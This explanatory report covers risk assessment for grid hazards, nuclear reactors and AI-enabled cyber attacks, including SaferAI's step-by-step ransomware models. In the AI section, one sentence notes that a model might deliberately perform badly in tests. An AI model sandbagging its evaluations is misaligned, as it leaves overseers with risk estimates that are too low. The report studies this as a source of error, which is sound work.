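NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, the fourth version of TPL-007, requires planners to run both design storms through a model of their grid at least every five years, at high and low demand, and check whether voltage would stay within acceptable limits. They must also calculate the current that each large transformer would carry. The transformer's owner must check for overheating if this current reaches 75 amperes per phase (on each of the transformer's three circuits) in the first design storm,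 or 85 amperes per phase in the second.

If the grid fails the study, planners have one year to write a plan to fix the problem. They then have two years to make changes that need no new hardware, such as new operating procedures, and four years to install equipment. They can ask for more time if the delay is beyond their control. A weakness could therefore remain for five years after the study finds it, even without an extension.

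NERC used frequency only to choose the storm that utilities must plan for. Each utility then checks whether its grid passes a physical test against that storm. It does not have to estimate how often the storm will happen or what a blackout would cost.

A grid that meets the standard is not safe from every geomagnetic storm. A transformer in service for 40 years has about a 33% chance of experiencing a storm at least as strong as a true 1-in-100-year event. North American grids came through a strong storm in May 2024 without a major blackout, but it is hard to know how much the standard contributed.

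### Metcalf and the rule for physical attacks

On 16 April 2013, attackers cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation, outside San Jose, California, and fired more than 100 rifle rounds at its equipment, damaging 17 transformers. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month and cost about $15 million.

The attack's cost was small for a large utility, so the attack would have carried little weight in a loss history. Regulators treated it as a warning about what a similar attack elsewhere could do. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard, and that November FERC approved the result, CIP-014.

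Under the standard, owners of important transmission substations first model the consequences of losing each one. A substation is critical if its loss could cause widespread instability, an uncontrolled break-up of the grid or a chain of further failures. An independent reviewer checks the list of critical substations. The owner then examines how someone could attack each one and writes a security plan, which another outside party reviews.

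Nobody has to estimate how often attacks will occur, and there is little basis for doing so. As with terrorism, past attacks are a poor guide because attackers may switch targets when security improves. *Physical Attack on the Power Grid* cites this uncertainty as its reason for not estimating the probability that an attack could black out most of the country.

CIP-014 applies to substations where an attack would do more than a threshold amount of damage to the wider grid, regardless of how likely an attack is. Attacks on substations below the threshold can still cause serious local outages. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days, but did not threaten the wider grid. NERC reviewed CIP-014 in 2023 and did not recommend extending it to more substations.

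### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

TPL-007 and CIP-014 only cover events that someone has already thought of. The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 resulted from a sequence of events that had never before caused a blackout on the European grid.

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes the day of the blackout as typical for spring, with plenty of solar and wind power. Voltage in Spain became more variable from about 09:00, and generators began to disconnect shortly after 12:30. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

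ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, led by two from grid operators that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E (2026) published the panel's final report on 20 March 2026. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, rapid cuts in generators' output, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and differences in how voltage was regulated. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel considered the system's inability to control overvoltage a key factor.

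In Spain the failure spread through rising voltage, whereas in Quebec the voltage had collapsed. Generators disconnect when voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. If a generator has been absorbing reactive power, its disconnection raises the voltage further, which causes more generators to disconnect. Cutting off customers, a standard emergency response when generation is short, can make high voltage worse because it reduces the load on the lines.

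ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* identifies that day's blackout as the first in continental Europe's connected grid to involve cascading generator disconnections along with rising voltage. Engineers already knew that high voltage could damage equipment and trip generators, but their plans did not adequately cover this interaction of many failures, including the failure of some generators to provide the voltage control the grid needed. Planners who test the grid by removing one element can miss such a cascade if they assume that everything else will work as it should.

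The expert panel on the Iberian blackout did not single out a culprit, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The panel recommended better monitoring, closer coordination and changes to operating practices, all using existing technology.

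Preparations for recovery helped even though planners had not foreseen the cause of the blackout. Digital Substation reports that operators restored service in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. They needed power stations that could start without the grid and connections to neighbours that still had power, which they would also have needed after a storm or an attack.

### A warning from large data centres

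American regulators have acted on a new hazard, the sudden loss of demand from data centres, before it has caused a major blackout. Data centres, many of them built for AI, can use as much electricity as a city and stop using it almost instantly. Grid planners have traditionally worried more about suddenly losing generation.

In July 2024 a faulty transmission line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. Data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Many were similarly set to switch after several dips within a minute. Frequency and voltage rose, but operators brought them back under control.

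NERC published a review of the incident in January 2025. That September it issued an alert recommending that grid companies get better models of large loads, study what would happen if several disconnected together, and set technical requirements before connecting them. Companies had to report what they were doing by early 2026, but an alert of this kind, unlike a standard, does not oblige them to follow the recommendations.

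NERC acted sooner in this case than regulators did on geomagnetic storms, for which FERC approved a planning standard 27 years after the Quebec blackout. But NERC still had an incident to learn from. It could act before a serious loss because grid operators had recorded the disturbance in detail, even though it did little harm.

### What a design event leaves out

These standards specify an event or a level of damage and require the grid to survive it or recover from it, regardless of how probable it is. Engineers can use this method where they know how the system responds to damage. Applying CIP-014 to attacks requires a good model of the grid but no record of past attacks.

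The choice of event can be criticised as arbitrary. Estimates of a 1-in-100-year local field ranged from about 7 to 17 V/km, and utilities might need different equipment at each end of that range. The choice of 100 years is also a judgement. NERC defended it partly by pointing out that utilities already designed lines for 1-in-50-year wind and ice. This shows that the choice is consistent with other practice, but not that it provides the right level of protection.

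Planners can reduce their dependence on a single figure by testing several field strengths. If a grid that survives 8 V/km would also survive 12 with a cheap change in operating procedures, the dispute over the exact figure hardly matters. If it would need hundreds of new devices, it is difficult to decide whether the extra safety is worth the money without some idea of how often such events occur. Outsiders can at least challenge a published design event, as Rivera and Backhaus did, whereas an expert's estimate inside a company's capital model is much harder to contest.

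Without probabilities, regulators also have trouble comparing hazards. A utility with $100 million to spend cannot tell from TPL-007 and CIP-014 whether it should protect transformers from storms or substations from gunmen. Veeramany and colleagues therefore argue for a single risk model that covers many hazards. They would build it from the vulnerability of each asset, as engineers do for nuclear plants, and use expert opinion where data are missing. They acknowledge that hazard models are good for earthquakes but weaker for geomagnetic storms.

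A firm can use the same method for some AI failures. A bank could require its payments to continue for three days after its AI supplier's model stops working, and test this by switching the model off in a drill. It would not have to estimate how often the supplier fails. But the bank would need a separate test of how it would cope with a model that kept running and approved the wrong payments. When the damage comes from a sequence of events that nobody listed for testing, as in Spain, the choice of tests matters more than their severity.

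## Estimating accidents that have never happened from the failure rates of parts

Veeramany and colleagues want a single risk model for the grid that uses probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering. This method estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of the parts and steps that lead to it. Engineers can use it for an accident that has never happened, provided they have seen the parts fail.

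In 1957, while Congress was preparing a law to limit reactor owners' liability for accidents, a U.S. government laboratory estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission first estimated the probability of such an accident by polling experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, it put the probability in the range of one in a million per reactor per year and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

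Operating experience could not settle the matter either. By 1975 American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. Under the 3/n rule, that record ruled out only rates above one melt in 67 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have more than one melt a year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) tried to do better. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed a team of about 60 people for three years. They studied two American plants in detail, one of each main type of water-cooled reactor, and extended the results to 100 reactors.

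### How event trees and fault trees work

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. With four systems, there are 16 paths from the burst pipe to an outcome. Engineers then remove the impossible paths, such as those in which the plant has no electricity but the emergency pumps, which need it, still run. The probability of a path is the probability of the first failure multiplied by the probability of each branch along it.

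A fault tree supplies the branch probabilities by working backward from the failure of one system to what would have to go wrong to cause it. A plant's safety equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current for its controls. Losing either one disables the equipment, so engineers add the two probabilities. If each is 0.001, the total is about 0.002. The plant loses alternating current only if both the outside grid and its diesel generators fail, so engineers multiply those probabilities. If the failures are independent, and the grid is unavailable one time in 50 and the diesels one time in 20, both are unavailable one time in 1,000.

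The engineers keep dividing each failure into smaller ones until they reach parts with a failure record, such as pumps, valves and pipes. They also include mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. Reactors had too short a history to supply all the failure rates, so Rasmussen's team took many from coal and oil power stations and chemical works, and raised them for parts that had to work in radiation or hot steam. The range of possible values spanned a factor of ten for many of these rates, 100 for some and 1,000 for a few. A computer repeatedly drew random values from each range to find the uncertainty in the result for a whole system.

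### From a power cut to a release of radioactivity

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. If nothing removes that heat, the cooling water boils away and the fuel melts. One of the study's more important accidents begins when a plant loses its connection to the grid. The normal cooling system needs outside power, so it stops, and an auxiliary system must take over. If that system fails, the operators have about an hour to restore outside power.

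| Step | Probability | Chance per reactor-year of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 0.2 a year | 1 in 5 |
| Auxiliary cooling fails | 0.00015 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Outside power does not return within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 1 in 167,000 |
| Power does not return in time to run the systems that trap radioactivity | 0.5 | 1 in 333,000 |
| Pressure bursts the containment building, and a large release follows | 0.6 | 1 in 556,000 |

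The probability in the second row depends on the event in the first. When outside power is available, auxiliary cooling has only a 0.00004 probability of failing. Without outside power, some of the pumps rely on diesel generators, and two reactors at this plant shared one of those generators. An analyst who used the lower figure would have underestimated the probability of the accident by a factor of almost four.

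The team worked through roughly 1,000 sequences that would melt a core and added up their probabilities to get about one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one-in-200 chance each year across 100 reactors. The team said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, for a range of one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 reactor-years. Most melts would do little harm outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. The study put the chance of an accident that soon killed 1,000 people or more at one in 100 million per reactor per year.

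### When backups fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities quickly gives very small numbers, which are correct only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure violates this assumption because one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a servicing mistake made on both. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each pump also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009, so the probability of both doing so at once is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total probability of losing both pumps is 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands.

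| Pumps installed | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |

The third pump adds almost no protection if the shared cause disables it as well. The owner would do better to keep two pumps and reduce the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth, perhaps by buying the pumps from different makers and putting them in separate rooms. Both pumps would then fail together about once in 5,050 demands.

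A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed the problem in March 1975, a few months before the study came out. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the sealing around some electrical cables. Cables for several safety systems ran close together, so the fire disabled many of those systems at once. Operators kept the core covered with a pump meant for another purpose. Rasmussen's team had judged fires to be a minor risk. After Browns Ferry, they roughly estimated that fires would add 20% to the core-melt probability from other causes, and they left their conclusion unchanged.

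### The Lewis review and the regulator's retreat

The study drew heavy criticism, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with misgivings about the study's summary. The NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its uncertainty was greater than the factor of five the study had given.

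Their sharpest example concerned common-cause failure. The study estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to insert when needed to shut down the reactor. One rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion demands. If one rod's failure meant a 1% chance that all would fail, the figure would be one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two bounds (the square root of their product) and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred to report only the bounds.

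They also cited a comparison with experience by NRC staff, who had counted one failed shutdown system in 659 reactor-years, found during a test in Germany. From this, the staff derived a failure rate for real demands four to five times the study's.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the study might have left out. Since 1975, no one had found a new accident sequence large enough to double the estimated risk, and some reviewers thought that missing accidents would add only modestly to it. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that any such calculation could give high confidence in a core-melt rate far below the limit set by operating experience, which was then about one in 100, based on roughly 300 reactor-years on the largest American reactors.

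Industry took the opposite view. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier work by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

On 18 January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with that of a meteor doing so. It also declared that it did not regard the study's numerical estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. But the commissioners wanted their staff to use the study's method more widely, above all to compare designs and rank accident sequences. Anyone who quoted the overall results had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates of probabilities far too low for experience to confirm,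 which was essentially von Hippel's objection.

### What happened at Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down as it should. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

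Emergency pumps started automatically and would have kept the core covered. But a gauge led the operators to think the system had too much water, so they cut back the flow. No one closed off the leak for more than two hours. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

The study had anticipated much of this. For the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island, it estimated that small leaks would cause about 2 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, more than any other source and roughly seven times as many as large pipe breaks, which had been the main focus of safety rules and research. It also gave weight to human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings.

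The study largely missed the possibility that operators might turn down a working safety system because they misunderstood what was happening. Its fault trees included errors such as forgetting a step or leaving a valve in the wrong position, which analysts can list by going through the written procedures. To foresee what happened at Three Mile Island, analysts would have had to imagine a situation in which the wrong action looked sensible to trained staff.

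Operators can also improvise and do better than a model assumes, as they did at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues considered the study's failure to allow for this a major reason its estimate might be too high. Human action therefore made the estimate uncertain in both directions.

The accident did not refute the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance that one would already have melted was less than 2.5%. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, the chance was under 12%. An accident this early is a reason to suspect that the true rate was higher, but one accident is not enough to estimate how much higher.

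### Core melts since then

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. A large part of the core has melted in five reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

The three melts at Fukushima were part of a single accident. An earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. The plant was designed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Each reactor had its own safety systems, but the same flood disabled them. The rate of accidents is therefore three in 20,000 reactor-years, and treating the five melts as independent events exaggerates the evidence against the study.

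| What is counted | Number | Average rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Melted reactors worldwide, wrongly treated as independent | 5 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| American accidents | 1 in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

Three accidents are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 2,300 and one in 32,000. The study's central estimate falls within that range, though it looks somewhat low. This record does not support the industry's claim that the estimate was probably pessimistic.

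The count also depends on which reactors and accidents are included. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. The table leaves out smaller melts at early or experimental power reactors, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding these would more than double the number of accidents. An average over six decades also combines old plants with ones their owners have since improved.

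The Fukushima accident unfolded much like the power cut in the worked example. Rasmussen's team had assumed that outside power would usually return within an hour, because American records of ordinary power cuts suggested it would. At Fukushima it took more than a week. The team had also estimated that earthquakes would melt a core at a typical American site about once in ten million reactor-years, and expected little risk from tidal waves. They identified the right sequence of failures but underestimated the risk of a single event causing all of them at several reactors at once.

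### Learning from near misses

Because there have been so few core melts, engineers also study incidents that could have led to one. Lewis and colleagues recommended analysing these precursors with the same trees, and the NRC began a programme to do this in 1979.

Analysts take a real incident and calculate the chance that, given what failed, the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose the plant in the worked example loses outside power but everything else works. The chance of a melt is 0.00015 × 0.2, or 3 in 100,000. If the auxiliary cooling is also broken, the chance is 0.2, because only the return of outside power can prevent a melt. If neither incident harms anyone, the two might look the same in a record of losses, but the second was more than 6,000 times as likely to cause a melt.

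The NRC counts an incident as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Adding up the probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives another estimate of the melt rate. This estimate relies less on theory than the original method does, because the first steps of each sequence happened.

The programme's first report, in 1982, identified 169 precursors at American plants between 1969 and 1979. It estimated a rate of severe core damage between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure. A few incidents, including Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire, accounted for most of that estimate, and the industry objected that it was far too high. If even the lower rate had persisted, American reactors would have had about eight such accidents by now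 instead of one. But plants improved after 1979, so the later record does not prove that the estimate was wrong for the period it covered.

Precursors are useful only if the warning reaches the people who need it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor similar in design to the one at Three Mile Island. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident there 18 months later.

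Another warning came in 2002, when inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The lining had not burst, but the NRC later estimated the chance that the damage would have led to a core melt at about 6 in 1,000.

### Where the method works

Probabilistic risk assessment suits reactors partly because their design stays largely the same for decades, so an analyst can trace every pipe and cable. Even so, results do not transfer easily from one reactor to another. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that many reactors in 1975 lacked an automatic pump switch that one of the two plants in the study had. For one kind of accident, that switch reduced the calculated chance of a meltdown tenfold. The supplier of an AI model can change far more than one switch in a single update.

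A plant may also differ from its drawings. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, objects that plant risk studies assume full compliance with safety rules and faultless designs, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year and hundreds of design problems. Rasmussen's team did check a sample of components and raised the failure rates of those that fell short, but such checks can't account for undiscovered faults.

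A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, and the fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes. Rasmussen's team could therefore work back from this physical condition and discard thousands of paths that did not lead to it. They still could not prove that their list of accident paths was complete, and they left out sabotage.

The method also needs parts that fail often enough to have a record. Where few failures have been recorded, experienced engineers can use their judgement, which Lewis and colleagues thought reasonable for individual steps. They compared these judgements to racetrack odds, which match results well because the people who set them have seen many races. They were warier of judgements about events that engineers had no experience of, such as a reactor vessel bursting.

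Engineers have had the most success using the method to rank weaknesses. In one of the study's sequences, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes too weak to hold it. One valve could fail open without anyone noticing, and if the second then failed, there would be a leak outside the containment building. The study ranked this sequence among the main causes of large releases and calculated that monthly tests would make it about 20 times less likely. By 1978, according to Lewis and colleagues, the problem had been fixed at the reactors concerned. The fix was worthwhile whether the original probability was 4 in a million, as the study estimated, or several times higher.

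A ranking is more robust than an absolute figure because an error that affects every sequence equally leaves the order unchanged, but errors that differ between sequences can change it. Analysts can compare two pumps with good records more confidently than they can compare a pump with a fire, and Lewis and colleagues did not accept the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes contributed little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines such calculations with engineering judgement, so it can require plants to protect against a hazard even when the calculated risk is small.

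## Building estimates of AI risk from steps and capabilities

AI systems have neither the failure records nor the stable design of a reactor, but researchers have begun adapting probabilistic risk assessment to them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, set out six steps for estimating how much harm people could do with AI. They object that AI developers' safety policies usually set thresholds for what a model can do without estimating how much harm would follow.

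### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyber attacks this gave 560 combinations, so they kept only realistic ones in which AI was likely to matter.
2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
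3. They estimate each of these figures without AI, using past attacks and expert review.
4. They choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how much an AI system could help.
5. Experts estimate how each figure would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer combines the estimates by simulation. The result is a range for the yearly damage, from which analysts can read off the chance that it exceeds a given amount.

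The invented figures below follow one scenario, in which criminal gangs use ransomware against small firms.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then running the ransomware | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the data | 80% | 80% |
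| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $233 million |

The attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so analysts multiply the probabilities of the steps, as they would along one path through an event tree. No figure above the bottom row rises by more than 50%, but the expected damage rises almost sixfold.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose each of the seven estimates with AI could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total will usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of the truth. If the experts overrate the AI's usefulness to criminals at every step, the total could be 3.6 times too high.

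A shared cause can also make it wrong to multiply the steps' average chances, even if each average is correct. Suppose skilled gangs make half of the break-ins, and have a 90% chance of running the ransomware and a 90% chance of then spreading it. The other gangs have a 10% chance of each. Each step's average chance across all break-ins is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 41%, because a gang that can do one step can usually do the other. Expected damage without AI is then about $66 million instead of $40 million.

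To allow for this, Murray and colleagues ask experts to judge each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. An expert who did so correctly would put the chance of spreading the ransomware at 82%, and multiplying the estimates would then be valid. But the models leave out some other connections. For instance, they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

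They also describe a common cause of error that could affect the estimates for every scenario. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly in tests, every estimate based on its scores will be too low.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

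Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set of answers came to 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, and each estimate came with a range and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

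For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, answer as five imaginary security experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the estimates further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

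Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But the researchers also found a statistical cause, which an invented example can show. In simplified form, they convert a best guess m and limits a and b into an average of

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI has a best guess of $1 million and limits of $0.5 million and $10 million. The average is about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $1.2 million but sets limits of $0.8 million and $1.6 million, the average drops to $1.2 million. The estimated risk halves even though the best guess for a typical attack rose. Claude often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers.

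The researchers could compare human and simulated experts on the one scenario that both had estimated. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

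The human experts also disagreed widely with one another. Their average for total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values largely determined it. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

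### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

The study used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had an AI model rank its tasks in several ways and a human expert check part of the ranking.

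For each factor, experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They might be asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI could complete more than nine times in ten. The experts also have to infer what else such an AI could do.

Suppose an expert puts an attacker's chance of getting into a network at 20% without AI, 24% with an AI that can solve tasks up to the difficulty of a medium puzzle, and 30% with one that can solve tasks up to that of a hard puzzle. If testing shows that an AI's limit is halfway between the two puzzles, analysts can estimate the chance at 27%. That estimate combines a measured test result with the expert's opinions, which are the 24% and 30% figures.

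The method is weakest where it converts a benchmark score into a change in attackers' success, because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, no objective data connect the two. Consulting more experts would not solve this, since they could all be wrong in the same way about how solving a puzzle relates to carrying out a real attack. The connection is especially weak for phishing, because neither benchmark tests an AI's ability to deceive people. Yet amateur phishing had the largest estimated increase from current AI.

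Test scores can mislead. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that small changes in a prompt can alter test results, and that testers may give a model less computing time or weaker tools than users will. Real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure. They conclude that test results alone cannot express risk, and that there is little guidance on building them into a risk model.

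Comparing people's success at an attack with and without AI would be more direct. Such experiments are expensive and quickly become outdated, and nobody can run a realistic one on state spies attacking a government. They also provide no direct evidence about future models, whereas experts can give an opinion on an AI that does not exist yet. The researchers chose benchmarks partly for that reason.

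### How the inputs differ from a reactor's

| | Nuclear plant | Cyber attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each step | Failure records of pumps, valves and other parts | Benchmark scores and expert judgement |
| Changes to the system | Few in decades | A new AI model every few months |
| What determines the outcome | Physical laws, equipment and operators | Attackers and defenders who adapt to each other |

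Cyber analysts have no equivalent of the power-station records that Rasmussen's team borrowed, and they lack good figures even for attacks without AI. Calculating a success rate requires a count of failed attempts, but criminals rarely disclose their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

Expert review partly makes up for this. In one test, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That suggests he would notice a badly wrong figure, but it does not show that the other nine were right. The test also did not cover estimates of how AI would change the probabilities.

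AI models are replaced rapidly, but because the experts' estimates depend on benchmark tasks, analysts can test a new model and estimate its risk from the results without consulting the experts again. This works only if the same score means much the same thing for different models. It also stops working once models can solve every task, because analysts can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half in 2025.

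Adaptation is harder to handle because criminals look for a way round each new defence, whereas a pump does not start failing in a new way when engineers install a backup. The Cl0p gang used to lock victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. An analyst who carefully estimated the chance of the gang locking the data would have been measuring a step it no longer needed.

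The cyber models leave out defenders' responses to AI and assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities, despite any safeguards. Both choices tend to make the estimates too high. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and include only a limited treatment of rare, enormous losses, which makes the estimates too low, and nobody knows which errors are larger.

### Using bands instead of precise probabilities

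Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues proposed a broader and less precise approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, analysts work forward from an AI system's capabilities and backward from possible harms, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees. Analysts also consider how a harm could grow, for example by accumulating over time or spreading through society.

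Murray and colleagues give the formula that this approach suggests for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2% gives a one in 1,000 chance of harm. Analysts then place the result in one of a set of broad bands, which together cover many orders of magnitude, and combine that band with a severity level to get one of ten risk levels.

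Bands suit estimates that could easily be several times too high or too low. But if each band covers a factor of ten, the sixfold increase in the ransomware example might not move the scenario into a higher band. Bands also do not prevent errors from multiplying. If each of the three probabilities could be ten times too low, their product could be 1,000 times too low.

Murray and colleagues think the approach may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own selection is too narrow because it favours attacks that have happened before.

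### Scenarios for events that nobody has listed

Calculating AI's effect as a multiple of past attacks does not work for a new kind of attack. If no amateur has ever attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the number of such attackers without AI is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues say that entirely unforeseen threats need a different approach.

In "Dark Speculation", Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for estimating risk from imagined disasters. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. In each round, one team writes a detailed account of a new disaster, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. The organisers add the result to a running total, publish it and begin another round, stopping when a further scenario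 is no longer worth its cost.

Keeping the two jobs apart lets the underwriters treat a frightening story sceptically. A detailed account also gives them something to count, such as the number of people exposed. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers. The authorities can also use the account to see where they might intervene, such as at the laboratory.

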